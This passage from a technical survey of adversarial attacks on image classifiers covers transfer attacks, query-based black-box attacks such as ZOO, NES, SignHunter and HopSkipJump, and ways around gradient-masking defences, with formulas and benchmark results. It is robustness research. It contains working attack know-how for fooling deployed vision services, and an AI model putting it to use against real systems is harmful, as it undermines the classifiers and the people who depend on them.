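Suppose perturbing region a alone raises the loss by 0.1, perturbing region b alone also raises it by 0.1, and perturbing both raises it by 0.5. Their interaction with no other regions perturbed is then 0.3. Zhang and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that attacks with many steps generally produce larger interactions than single-step attacks, and that larger interactions go with worse transfer. They attribute the worse transfer to different networks often ranking different labels second. Perturbing a combination of regions that pushes the surrogate towards its second-ranked label may have little effect on a network that ranks another label second.

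Zhang and colleagues show that momentum is one of twelve methods that reduce interactions. This explains the original puzzle as well as momentum's benefit. It also implies that penalising interactions directly should improve transfer, and they report that it does. In a 2026 comparison of transfer attacks, however, an attack with an interaction penalty did about as well as plain MI-FGSM. Small interactions may be a common sign of a transferable perturbation without being the main cause.

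Overfitting has the broadest support of these accounts because it fits the effects of more steps, smaller steps and additional surrogates. However, it describes poor transfer better than it explains why momentum improves it. The flatness and interaction accounts are attempts to specify what an overfitted perturbation looks like, and they may be compatible.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

The 2026 comparison comes from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which reviews over a hundred transfer attacks and tests many of them under the same conditions. The tests used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate to make adversarial examples from 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The targets included four vision transformers, which split an image into patches and use attention to relate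 them. The table gives the average success rate for each type of target.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Three other convolutional networks | Four vision transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% | 28.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 100% | 54.9% | 24.7% | 31.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 65.0% | 46.7% | 40.8% |
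| PGN | 98.7% | 86.8% | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% |

The puzzling result from 2017 persists, with I-FGSM doing worse than FGSM on every type of unseen model. MI-FGSM still does better than both, but its lead over FGSM on convolutional networks is only about four points, compared with twenty on Inception v4 in 2017. Its advantage evidently depends on the surrogate and the target.

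The biggest gains since then have come from attacks that sample gradients around the current image. VMI-FGSM doubles MI-FGSM's success on vision transformers, and MEF more than triples it. Every attack in these comparisons runs for ten steps, which favours methods that compute many gradients per step.

Wang and colleagues found that several later methods did worse than VMI-FGSM, and blamed earlier papers for comparing new attacks with weak baselines. Direction tuning, Yang and colleagues' remedy for oscillation, had an average success rate of 41.2% over all the models, compared with 52.7% for VMI-FGSM. These averages are misleading as a test of transfer because they include ResNet-50, the surrogate. Leaving it out lowers I-FGSM's average from 27.7% to 21.7%, but FGSM's only from 30.3% to 28.7%.

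Every attack from FGSM to VMI-FGSM fooled the adversarially trained model on between 39.7% and 41.9% of images. This narrow range suggests that the model misclassifies most of these images even without an attack.

The best attack in the comparison, OPS, changes the input as well as the optimiser. It computes gradients through many random transformations and perturbations of the image, and it reached 94.8% on the vision transformers and 82.0% on the defences. MI-FGSM remains the usual base for methods of this kind, and Wang and colleagues use it as the default optimiser for most other categories of attack. Some researchers have tried to replace its sign step. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, for example, uses an adaptive matrix instead.

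Attackers can also use vision transformers as surrogates. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) changes how the transformer computes its output during the attack and uses MI-FGSM for the updates. It averaged a success rate of 88.9%, compared with 85.3% for PGN. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) attacks four modified transformers together, which raised I-FGSM's success rate on another transformer, LeViT-256, from 78.6% to 95.4%. Success rates were much lower on convolutional networks, so transfer between the two families is difficult in both directions.

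## When exact gradients are missing or misleading (2017 to 2026)

The attacks described so far differ in how many gradients they compute, what they take from each one and which model supplies it.

| Attack | Gradients per image | What the attack uses | Smoothness it relies on | Whose gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | One or more per iteration, for every c | Signs and sizes | The gradient should change smoothly | Target's |
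| FGSM | 1 | Signs | The signs should hold across the whole budget | Target's or surrogate's |
| I-FGSM, PGD | 1 per step, usually 7 to 100 steps | Signs | The signs should hold over one step | Target's or surrogate's |
| Frank-Wolfe (l-infinity) | 1 per step | Signs of a running average | Only the convergence proof needs it | Target's |
| DeepFool | 1 per label per step | Signs and sizes | The scores should be nearly linear over one step | Target's |
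| Carlini and Wagner | Up to 200,000 | Signs and sizes | No strict requirement | Target's |
| DDN | 100 to 1,000 | Signs and relative sizes | No strict requirement | Target's |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | Signs of a weighted sum | The signs should hold over one step | Surrogate's |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | Signs of a weighted sum | Little, because it averages nearby gradients | Surrogate's |

An attacker may have no access to the target's gradients, or the gradients may be zero, random or undefined. The attacker can instead compute gradients on a surrogate model, but this works only if the resulting adversarial examples also fool the target. Otherwise, the attacker can try to estimate useful perturbation directions from the target's outputs.

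### Measuring the slope one pixel at a time

With query access to scores, an attacker can compute the loss at any image they choose. Let eᵢ be the change that raises number i of the image by 1 and leaves the rest alone, and let g be the input gradient. For a smooth loss and a small h,

J(x + h·eᵢ, y) − J(x − h·eᵢ, y) = 2h·gᵢ + terms in h³ and higher powers

The terms in h² cancel because they are the same on both sides of x. Dividing by 2h gives the finite-difference estimate

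gᵢ ≈ (J(x + h·eᵢ, y) − J(x − h·eᵢ, y)) / 2h

The error shrinks with h², but if h is too small, rounding errors in the scores outweigh the difference between them. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used h = 0.0001.

Estimating one gradient for an image with d numbers takes 2d queries, or 536,406 for the colour images of 299 by 299 pixels that Inception v3 takes. ZOO updates only 128 numbers at a time, so each step takes 256 queries. On photographs it also optimises a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit the image, which cuts the number of variables from 268,203 to 3,072.

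ZOO minimises the Carlini and Wagner objective with Adam, applied to each coordinate separately, rather than with PGD steps. The original margin loss uses the network's raw scores, which an attacker with query access may not see, so ZOO uses the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two raw scores, so the loss is the same apart from rounding.

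The attack fooled small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on every image in the untargeted tests. Its average l2 distances were 1.50 and 0.200, compared with 1.48 and 0.180 for the white-box attack it was based on. On Inception v3, with at most 384,000 queries per image, it succeeded on 88.9% of images with perturbations about three times as long as the white-box attack's. One hard targeted attack, which made the network classify a bagel as a "grand piano", needed about 3.9 million queries to first succeed.

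Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method. One more query, at x itself, is enough to estimate the second derivative for every coordinate. Adam still found smaller perturbations in most of the tests. With Newton's method, the average untargeted distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.236.

### Measuring the slope in random directions

The attacker can also change every pixel at once. For a direction u and a small σ,

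(J(x + σu, y) − J(x − σu, y)) / 2σ ≈ u·g

This gives one number, the slope along u. Multiplying it by u gives a vector whose entry i is

gᵢ·uᵢ² + uᵢ·(the sum of gⱼ·uⱼ over all other entries j)

Suppose the attacker draws the entries of u independently, with an average of 0 and an average square of 1. The first term then averages to gᵢ and the second to zero. Averaging over n random directions therefore gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

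ĝ = the average of u·(J(x + σu, y) − J(x − σu, y)) / 2σ

The estimate takes 2n queries, and n can be far smaller than d.

Two methods use this formula with different random directions. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues use natural evolution strategies (NES), which draws each direction's entries from a normal distribution. They derive it as the gradient of the average loss over noisy copies of the image, so NES smooths the loss much as VMI-FGSM does. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) sets each entry to 1 or −1 at random.

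In the two-pixel classifier, the gradient is about (−1.33, 1.00). The slope along (1, 1) is −0.33, which gives the estimate (−0.33, −0.33), with the wrong sign for the second pixel. The slope along (1, −1) is −2.33, which gives (−2.33, 2.33), with both signs right. The average of the two estimates is (−1.33, 1.00), the exact gradient. With thousands of pixels and only a few dozen directions, the average is still very noisy.

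Having estimated the gradient, Ilyas and colleagues put it into the PGD update:

δ ← Π(δ + α·sign(ĝ))

They ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05 and succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or 231 steps at 50 queries per gradient estimate. ZOO's formula requires about 50 times as many queries for a single full gradient.

The same substitution works when the step uses the raw gradient instead of its sign. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) present SPSA as a step of this kind, using an estimated gradient and followed by projection. They also tried NES and ZOO, and judged that the choice of gradient-free method mattered relatively little.

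### Why a rough estimate is enough

For a small sign step, the rise in the loss depends on which signs are right:

rise ≈ α·(the sum of |gᵢ| where the sign is right − the sum of |gᵢ| where it is wrong)

A mistake on a pixel with a small gradient does little to weaken the attack. Random-direction estimates make most of their mistakes on such pixels, because the noise is about equally large for every pixel and only the large gradients exceed it.

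A very poor gradient estimate can help even when all entries of the true gradient are equally large. With n directions, the noise in each entry of ĝ is about √(d/n) times the true value. For Inception v3 and 25 directions, the noise is about a hundred times the true value, and only about 50.4% of the signs are correct. The expected rise in the loss is 0.8% of what the exact signs would achieve, but still about four times the typical effect of choosing every sign at random. As in the linear explanation of adversarial examples, a tiny advantage on each input value adds up over all 268,203 of them, and the attack takes hundreds of steps.

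In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how many gradient signs an attack needs to get right. They took one FGSM step with ε = 0.05 on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, using the true sign for a chosen share of the entries and random signs for the rest. When a random 20% of entries had the true sign, the step still caused more than 60% of the images to be misclassified. About half of the random signs were also right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct.

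The formula makes this result less surprising. The random signs cancel on average, which leaves a fifth of FGSM's first-order effect, the same as an exact FGSM step with ε = 0.01. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, FGSM halved Inception v3's accuracy with budgets about that small.

The 60% may also include images that the classifier got wrong without any attack. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the experiment and counted only images that the model had classified correctly. When they used the true signs for the 30% of entries with the largest gradients, about 70% of images fooled the model on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

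### Using what the attacker already knows

*Prior Convictions* proves that NES gives nearly the same estimate as least squares, which is the best possible if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. But an attacker can use earlier gradients as a guide, because gradients at successive steps of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so an attacker can estimate one value for a whole square of pixels.

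The paper's attack uses both facts. It borrows from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated choices in which the player learns only the result of the choice made. The attack keeps a running guess v at the gradient direction and repeats three steps:

1. Move the image a short way in the direction of v, within the budget.
2. Pick a random direction u, and query the loss after small moves along v + u and v − u, with u scaled down.
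3. Shift v towards whichever of the two moves gave the higher loss, in proportion to the difference.

Each round needs only two queries to update v, because v carries over information from earlier rounds. MI-FGSM also carries over earlier gradients, but to improve transfer rather than to save queries. To use the similarity between neighbouring pixels, the attack stores v at a lower resolution and enlarges it before changing the image.

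With an l-infinity budget and a limit of 10,000 queries, the bandit attack failed on 4.6% of images for Inception v3, compared with 22.2% for NES. Its successful runs took 1,117 queries on average, compared with 1,735 for NES. These averages understate the saving, because the bandit attack's average includes difficult images on which NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack averaged 703 queries.

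### Searching for the signs directly

An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient's components doesn't need to estimate their sizes. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's SignHunter starts with an arbitrary sign for each pixel and queries the loss with every pixel moved by ε in the chosen direction. It then flips all the signs and keeps the change if the loss rises. It does the same for each half of the pixels, then each quarter, and so on down to single pixels.

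In the two-pixel classifier with ε = 0.1, suppose the search starts from (+, +), which raises the score z by 0.1 and so lowers the loss. Flipping both signs gives (−, −), which lowers z by 0.1, so the attack keeps it. Flipping the first sign then gives (+, −), which raises z by 0.7, so the attack flips it back. Flipping the second sign gives (−, +), which lowers z by 0.7. After four queries, the attack has found the FGSM perturbation.

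A full SignHunter search takes about 2d queries. If the loss is close to linear over the perturbation budget, the result is at least as good as FGSM. Flipping one sign at a time would need only d + 1 queries, but it makes slow progress at first, whereas SignHunter can correct thousands of signs with a single query. On an ordinary MNIST network, SignHunter succeeded on every image after an average of 12 queries.

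Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly motivate the search with a theorem that finding d hidden signs takes at least d/log₂(d + 1) queries. They describe this as a guarantee of efficiency, but a lower bound only rules out using fewer queries. The theorem also assumes that each query returns the number of wrong signs, which no classifier does. The experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that was used in a public challenge. SignHunter reduced its accuracy to 47.2% with 5,000 queries per image. White-box PGD, with 20 steps and 10 restarts, reduced it to 45.7%. On this model, exact gradients lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points more, but PGD needed far fewer passes through the network.

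SignHunter also broke ensemble adversarial training, a defence against transferred attacks. One Inception v3 model trained this way had an error of 26.7% on clean images and 33.4% under the strongest of a series of transferred attacks. SignHunter raised the error to 40.6% after 20 queries per image and to 90.8% after 1,000.

SignHunter is weaker with an l2 budget because it always changes every pixel by the same amount. On ImageNet, the bandit attack needed fewer queries than SignHunter to reach success rates above about 35%.

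### When the model returns only labels

A label carries much less information than a score. A small change to the image almost always leaves the label the same, which makes the finite difference of labels zero.

Ilyas and colleagues construct a substitute score by adding small random noise to the current image 50 times and recording how often the model returns the target label. This share changes gradually as the image approaches the boundary, so NES can estimate its gradient. The attack starts from a photograph of the target class, so that the target label appears at all, and moves towards the original image while keeping that label.

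With 50 queries for each score and 50 scores for each gradient, one step takes about 2,500 queries. The label-only attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. When the model also returned the probability of its top label, the median fell to 49,624. One commercial image service charged $2.40 per thousand queries at the time. At that price, the label-only attack would cost about $6,500 and the attack with full scores about $28.

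HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, is more economical because it works at the decision boundary, where labels are most informative. It is a smallest-change attack and starts from any image that the model already gets wrong. Each iteration has three parts:

1. A binary search along the line to the original image finds a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. The attack queries the labels at many points a short distance from there, in random directions u. It gives a direction a value of 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average of each direction multiplied by its value estimates the direction that leads most directly away from the boundary.
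3. The attack takes a step in that direction, using only the signs if it is measuring distance in the l-infinity norm. The next binary search then brings it back to the boundary, usually closer to the original image.

The estimate works because a smooth boundary looks flat close up. For every random direction that leans one way along the boundary, an equally likely one leans the other way and has the same value, so the parts along the boundary cancel, while the parts that point into the wrong-label region add up. In the two-pixel classifier, moving right or down gives label A and moving left or up gives label B. The estimate from these four directions alone is (−0.5, 0.5), which already has the correct signs. With many evenly spread directions, the estimate points exactly along (−0.8, 0.6), the shortest way across the boundary.

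If the starting point is slightly off the boundary, most directions get the same value. HopSkipJump therefore subtracts the average value before combining the directions, which reduces the noise.

### Gradients that exist but don't help

With white-box access, an attacker can differentiate through the whole model, but a defence may make the resulting gradients useless. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Wiyatno and colleagues define several forms of it. Shattered gradients come from operations with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients come from random operations, so the gradient from one run may not apply to the next. Vanishing gradients are close to zero, often because the defence passes the image through a long chain of computations. The term "obfuscated gradients" covers all three.

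Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced that term in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), along with remedies for each form. For shattered gradients, their attack runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass but replaces the operation that shatters the gradient with a differentiable approximation on the backward pass. Suppose the two-pixel classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel then has no effect, so the gradient is zero. But rounding returns a value close to its input, so the attacker can treat its derivative as 1. The gradient again points along (−4, 3), and PGD can proceed.

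Switching to queries doesn't automatically solve this problem. With h = 0.0001, ZOO's two queries would usually round to the same image, so the estimated gradient would also be zero. The probe has to be large enough to cross a rounding threshold.

For stochastic gradients, the remedy is to raise the average loss over the defence's random choices:

maximise the average of J(t(x + δ), y) over random t, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

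where t is the random transformation. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker samples several transformations at each step and averages the results. For vanishing gradients, Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in for the long computation or rewrote the problem in variables that avoid it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 as secure against white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two defences used adversarial training.

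Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time, partly by replacing gradients with SPSA. The table shows the accuracy they measured for five defences, first under the kind of attack used in earlier evaluations and then under their own. The budget was 2 brightness levels on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Dataset | Earlier kind of attack | New attack | Accuracy, earlier | Accuracy, new |
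|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | Transfer | SPSA | 15% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Transfer | SPSA | 75% | 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Fixed set of transformations | Gradients of the average loss | 36% | 1% |
| Denoiser | ImageNet | Transfer | PGD through denoiser and classifier | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | PGD | SPSA | 47% | 51% |

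PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more probable pixel values before classifying it. This takes many steps, and the gradient vanishes when backpropagated through them. SPSA estimates the gradient only by comparing outputs on nearby inputs, so it doesn't matter how the defence computes those outputs.

The denoiser that won the 2017 contest had usable gradients. Earlier tests had made adversarial examples on the classifier alone and then passed them through the denoiser. Attacking the denoiser and classifier as a single network was enough to reduce accuracy to zero.

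Adversarial training was the control. If it had merely hidden the model's gradients, SPSA should have found many adversarial examples that PGD missed, but it did so on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports the same pattern for a stronger adversarially trained model, which had 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA. If the gradients are sound, one would expect a gradient-free attack to do slightly worse than PGD, since estimating gradients adds noise. This pattern is only indirect evidence of robustness, because both attacks could miss the same examples.

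### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) raises the same question about image classifiers trained with reinforcement learning. For each training image, the network picks a label, half of the time by sampling from its own predicted probabilities and half of the time uniformly at random. It gets a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise.

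With this reward, the training loss is the ordinary cross-entropy when the sampled label is right and zero when it is wrong. The method therefore amounts to ordinary training that randomly skips images, more often those where the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training also ran for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the ordinary networks.

In the main result, for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, PGD with an l2 budget of 7 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 5.0%, while the network trained by reinforcement learning kept 55.8%. Along the attack's path, the reinforcement-learning network had smaller gradients, and successive gradients often pointed in opposing directions. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary network. Zou and colleagues conclude that unstable gradients stop the attack from making progress.

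Other attacks removed most of the advantage. The next table shows the accuracy of the six-layer networks. The last two columns are for networks that were also adversarially trained, using FGSM examples with a budget of 3/255.

| Attack | Ordinary | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary, adversarial | Reinforcement learning, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l2 budget of 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
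| PGD, l-infinity budget of 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 25.1% | 38.5% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Transfer from the ordinary network, l2 | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |

Square Attack changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it needs no gradients. The paper gives a budget of 7.0 for APGD and Square Attack without naming the norm. The results suggest an l-infinity budget of about seven brightness levels.

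The network trained by reinforcement learning classified only 8.3% of the transferred examples correctly, and these stay within the same l2 budget of 7. Its true robust accuracy at that budget therefore can't be much above 8%. For most of the 55.8% of inputs that it classified correctly under PGD, adversarial examples existed but the attack failed to find them.

The paper's PGD results lead to the same conclusion without a second model. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within an l-infinity budget of 16/255 has an l2 length of at most 3.48. An l2 budget of 3.5 therefore allows every such perturbation, and a perfect l2 attack would do at least as much damage as any l-infinity attack within 16/255. The table shows this comparison at three budgets.

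| l-infinity budget | Greatest l2 length it allows | Accuracy under l-infinity PGD | Larger l2 budget | Accuracy under l2 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 49.3% | 1.0 | 70.1% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 15.8% | 2.0 | 69.1% |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 4.2% | 3.5 | 65.5% |

At an l2 budget of 3.5, the attack missed adversarial examples for at least 61% of the test images. It was also weak against some undefended models. A pretrained ResNet-18 with ordinary training kept 67.6% accuracy at a budget of 7. Zou and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, but a fault in the attack seems much more likely, because DDN had fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of average length 0.15, nearly fifty times smaller than that budget.

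The paper takes the small gap under l-infinity PGD as support for its explanation, because the sign discards the gradient sizes that reinforcement learning changes. However, its l2 attack also discards the gradient's overall length, by dividing by it. Tiny gradients could still weaken the l2 attack in practice, because software often puts a minimum on the length before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. This would shorten the l2 step but leave a sign step at full size. A highly confident network would produce such gradients with cross-entropy, so running the l2 attack with the margin loss would test whether they explain the difference between the two attacks.

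Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning does not remove adversarial examples and only makes them harder to find. They still see a practical benefit because many evaluations use PGD by default. But PGD's most common form, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, reduces the accuracy of the network trained with reinforcement learning to 15.8%, within three points of the ordinary network's accuracy.

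The combination with adversarial training has better support. It beat ordinary adversarial training by 13 points under Square Attack and by 21 points on transferred examples, and neither attack uses the target's gradients. But if this network also trained for 2,000 passes, it learned from about twenty times as many adversarial examples, which could explain the lead. The lead under Square Attack was also much smaller on harder datasets, at 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 points on ImageNet-100, a 100-label subset of ImageNet. On ImageNet-100, accuracy on clean images fell from 58.0% to 45.9%.

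## Is the sign step sound optimisation? Step sizes and convergence (2019 to 2026)

Most methods for an l-infinity budget, from FGSM to the query attacks, use only the signs of a gradient, which textbook optimisation methods rarely do. Since 2019, researchers have argued over whether the sign step is a sound way to solve the fixed-budget problem or a convention that happens to work.

### The sign as a choice of step size

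Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Step-size*, start from a simple identity. Any nonzero number divided by its own absolute value gives its sign, so the PGD update for pixel i, before clipping, is

δᵢ ← δᵢ + (α/|gᵢ|)·gᵢ

The sign step is a raw-gradient step in which each pixel has its own step size, α/|gᵢ|. With a gradient of (0.8, −0.001) and α = 0.01, the two step sizes are 0.0125 and 10. Since clipping is a true projection, I-FGSM and PGD are projected gradient methods with an unusual step-size rule. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* develops this interpretation.

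The rule is unusual because it uses only the current gradient. AdaGrad, a well-known optimiser for training, also gives each coordinate its own step size, but bases it on every gradient so far:

δᵢ ← δᵢ + α·gᵢ/√(the sum of the squares of all gᵢ so far)

If the sum contains only the current gradient, the denominator is |gᵢ| and AdaGrad becomes the sign step. If the sum also includes all past gradients, the denominator never shrinks, so no pixel's step size ever rises.

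On the one-pixel image whose loss peaks at 0.3ε, I-FGSM with α = 0.25ε keeps alternating between 0.25ε and 0.5ε. If the loss is a parabola, AdaGrad with the same α moves to 0.25ε, 0.291ε, 0.298ε and 0.2997ε. Its steps shrink because each new gradient is small compared with the first.

MI-FGSM fits the same pattern, with two step-size rules instead of one. It is Polyak's heavy-ball method with each new gradient divided by its l1 norm and each entry of the accumulated sum divided by its absolute value. This equivalence is exact only without constraints, because clipping shortens the step but leaves the accumulated sum unchanged.

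The identity shows why the usual convergence proofs fail for the sign step near a smooth peak. The gradient shrinks towards zero there, so α/|gᵢ| grows without limit, but the proofs need bounded step sizes. Any update that moves each pixel in the direction of its gradient is a raw-gradient step with some choice of step sizes, so the identity doesn't establish that the sign step is sound.

### A classifier that traps the sign step

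The strongest objection comes from research on training, where sign steps reduce the data that machines have to send one another. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, constructed convex functions that sign descent cannot minimise. One of them is

f(u₁, u₂) = k·|u₁ + u₂| + |u₁ − u₂|, with k between 0 and 1

The minimum of f is at (0, 0). A small ReLU network can compute f, because |u| = max(0, u) + max(0, −u), so we can turn the example into an image classifier. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values of two pixels minus 0.5, set k = 0.5, and let the model return label A when the score z = f − 0.05 is 0 or more. The clean image is at (0.15, 0.05), where z = 0.15. A budget of ε = 0.15 is just enough to reach (0, 0), where z = −0.05 and the model misclassifies the image.

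At the clean image, the gradient of z is (1.5, −0.5). To lower z, a sign step lowers u₁ and raises u₂ by the same amount, so their sum stays at 0.2. Once u₁ is smaller than u₂, the gradient becomes (−0.5, 1.5), and the next sign step goes back along the same line. The score never falls below 0.05 on this line, so I-FGSM fails whatever step sizes it uses. (The one exception is a step that lands exactly on u₁ = u₂, where the gradient is undefined and the result depends on the convention.)

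A raw-gradient step with α = 0.01 moves to (0.135, 0.055), which lowers the sum to 0.19. Later steps lower it further, and the attack succeeds after about a dozen. The margin loss, −z, is concave and has only one peak, so the sign step's failure isn't due to a poor local maximum.

Random starts and momentum, two common additions to the sign step, both help. PGD's random start escapes the trap if the starting values add up to less than 0.1, which happens two times in nine, so ten restarts with small steps would succeed about 92% of the time. With momentum, the gradients on the two sides of the line add up to (1, 1), so their accumulated sum eventually lowers both pixels. Karimireddy and colleagues say their counterexamples extend to sign methods with momentum. In this example that is true for a decay factor μ below 1 if k is small enough, but MI-FGSM usually sets μ = 1, so the shared part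 of the gradients builds up until the attack leaves the line.

In another counterexample, the gradient is random, equal to 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 otherwise. Its average is 0.25, but its sign is negative three times out of four, so sign descent moves the wrong way on average. An attacker facing a defence that makes random choices should therefore average the sampled gradients before taking the sign, since averaging the signs can reverse the direction.

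Karimireddy and colleagues fix sign descent with error feedback, which stores what the sign step discards and adds it to the next gradient step. In the two-pixel trap with α = 0.01, the first intended step is (0.015, −0.005). The method moves each pixel by the average size, 0.01, in the direction of its sign, and stores the difference, (0.005, 0.005). Adding this to the next intended step gives (0.02, 0), so only the first pixel moves and the attack leaves the line.

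### Guarantees for smooth losses

The trap depends on the sharp corners in f. Balles and colleagues show that sign descent has guarantees when the gradient can't change too quickly. Their lower bound for a single step implies that the loss must rise at every attack step with ‖g‖₁ > αL/2, where L is again the limit on how quickly the gradient changes. With a fixed α, the guarantee no longer holds near a peak, and the attack may hover there.

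An attacker can avoid this by shrinking α over time or by setting it to ‖g‖₁/L. With α = ‖g‖₁/L, every pixel still moves by the same amount, which shrinks with the gradient. Each step raises the loss by at least ‖g‖₁²/(2L). Over T steps, the average of ‖g‖₁² is at most 2LΔ/T, where Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the highest possible loss. The method therefore approaches a stationary point without a preset schedule for shrinking α. Balles and colleagues prove this for problems without constraints, so their proof doesn't directly cover an attack confined to a box.

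For a raw-gradient step, the guaranteed rise is ‖g‖₂²/(2L₂), where L₂ bounds how fast the gradient changes in the l2 norm. Either step can have the larger guarantee. For an image with d numbers, ‖g‖₁² can be up to d times ‖g‖₂², which favours the sign step, but L can also be up to d times L₂, which can cancel this advantage. The sign step has the larger guarantee when the gradient is spread evenly over many pixels and L is well below d·L₂. For L to be that low, the curvature should lie mostly along individual coordinates and be much higher in a few directions than in the rest.

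In tests on artificial quadratic problems, sign descent outperformed gradient descent when both curvature conditions held. Gradient descent did much better when the curvature was more even and ran diagonally across the coordinates. Balles and colleagues cite evidence that neural network training often meets both conditions. That evidence concerns curvature with respect to the weights, and curvature with respect to the pixels could be quite different.

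### AdaI-FGM, AdaMI-FGM and AdaMI

AdaGrad is the obvious remedy if the sign step's weakness is that it forgets past gradients. Tao and colleagues turned it into an attack called AdaI-FGM. They also tested a version that divides every pixel's gradient by one shared number, calculated from the l1 norms of all the gradients so far. Their AdaMI-FGM attack adds a small share of the last move to the AdaI-FGM step, and HBI-FGSM adds the same share to an ordinary sign step. They made adversarial examples on Inception v3 with a budget of 16 brightness levels and ten steps, and measured how often these examples fooled other models.

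| Attack | Inception v4 | Inception ResNet v2 | ResNet-101 | Defended Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 21.2% | 19.3% | 16.9% | 5.3% |
| HBI-FGSM | 32.3% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| AdaI-FGM | 45.7% | 42.9% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| AdaI-FGM, shared scale | 42.3% | 39.4% | 30.9% | 10.8% |
| AdaMI-FGM | 46.2% | 42.2% | 34.4% | 8.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 44.0% | 40.8% | 35.1% | 13.7% |

AdaI-FGM more than doubled I-FGSM's success on Inception v4 without momentum. The version with a shared scale did almost as well, so giving each pixel its own step size can't be the main reason for the improvement.

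Larger steps may explain much of AdaI-FGM's gain over I-FGSM. Tao and colleagues tuned AdaI-FGM's α to 1/16, while I-FGSM moved by a tenth of the budget at each step. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, AdaI-FGM's first step uses almost the whole budget. If they run from −1 to 1, as is usual for Inception models, it uses half. Longer perturbations tend to transfer better, so a fair comparison would also tune I-FGSM's step size.

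The December 2025 paper comes closer to such a comparison, because it sets the step size α to a tenth of the budget for every attack. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, AdaGrad raised I-FGSM's success rate only from 20.6% to 21.4% on Inception v3 and from 24.9% to 28.4% on DenseNet-121. The models and budget differ from those in 2023, but the gain nearly disappeared, which suggests that step size mattered more than the averaging.

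AdaMI-FGM raised the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM did, but this didn't reliably improve transfer. It did better than MI-FGSM in six of the twelve tests on undefended targets and worse in all twelve on defended ones. Tao and colleagues conclude that solving the optimisation problem more accurately doesn't by itself make examples transfer. They suggest changing the loss, for example by penalising interactions between parts of the perturbation.

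*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* instead keeps MI-FGSM's accumulated sum g and replaces only the sign. Its attack, AdaMI, repeats

vᵢ ← β·vᵢ + (1 − β)·gᵢ²

δᵢ ← δᵢ + α·gᵢ/√vᵢ, with clipping

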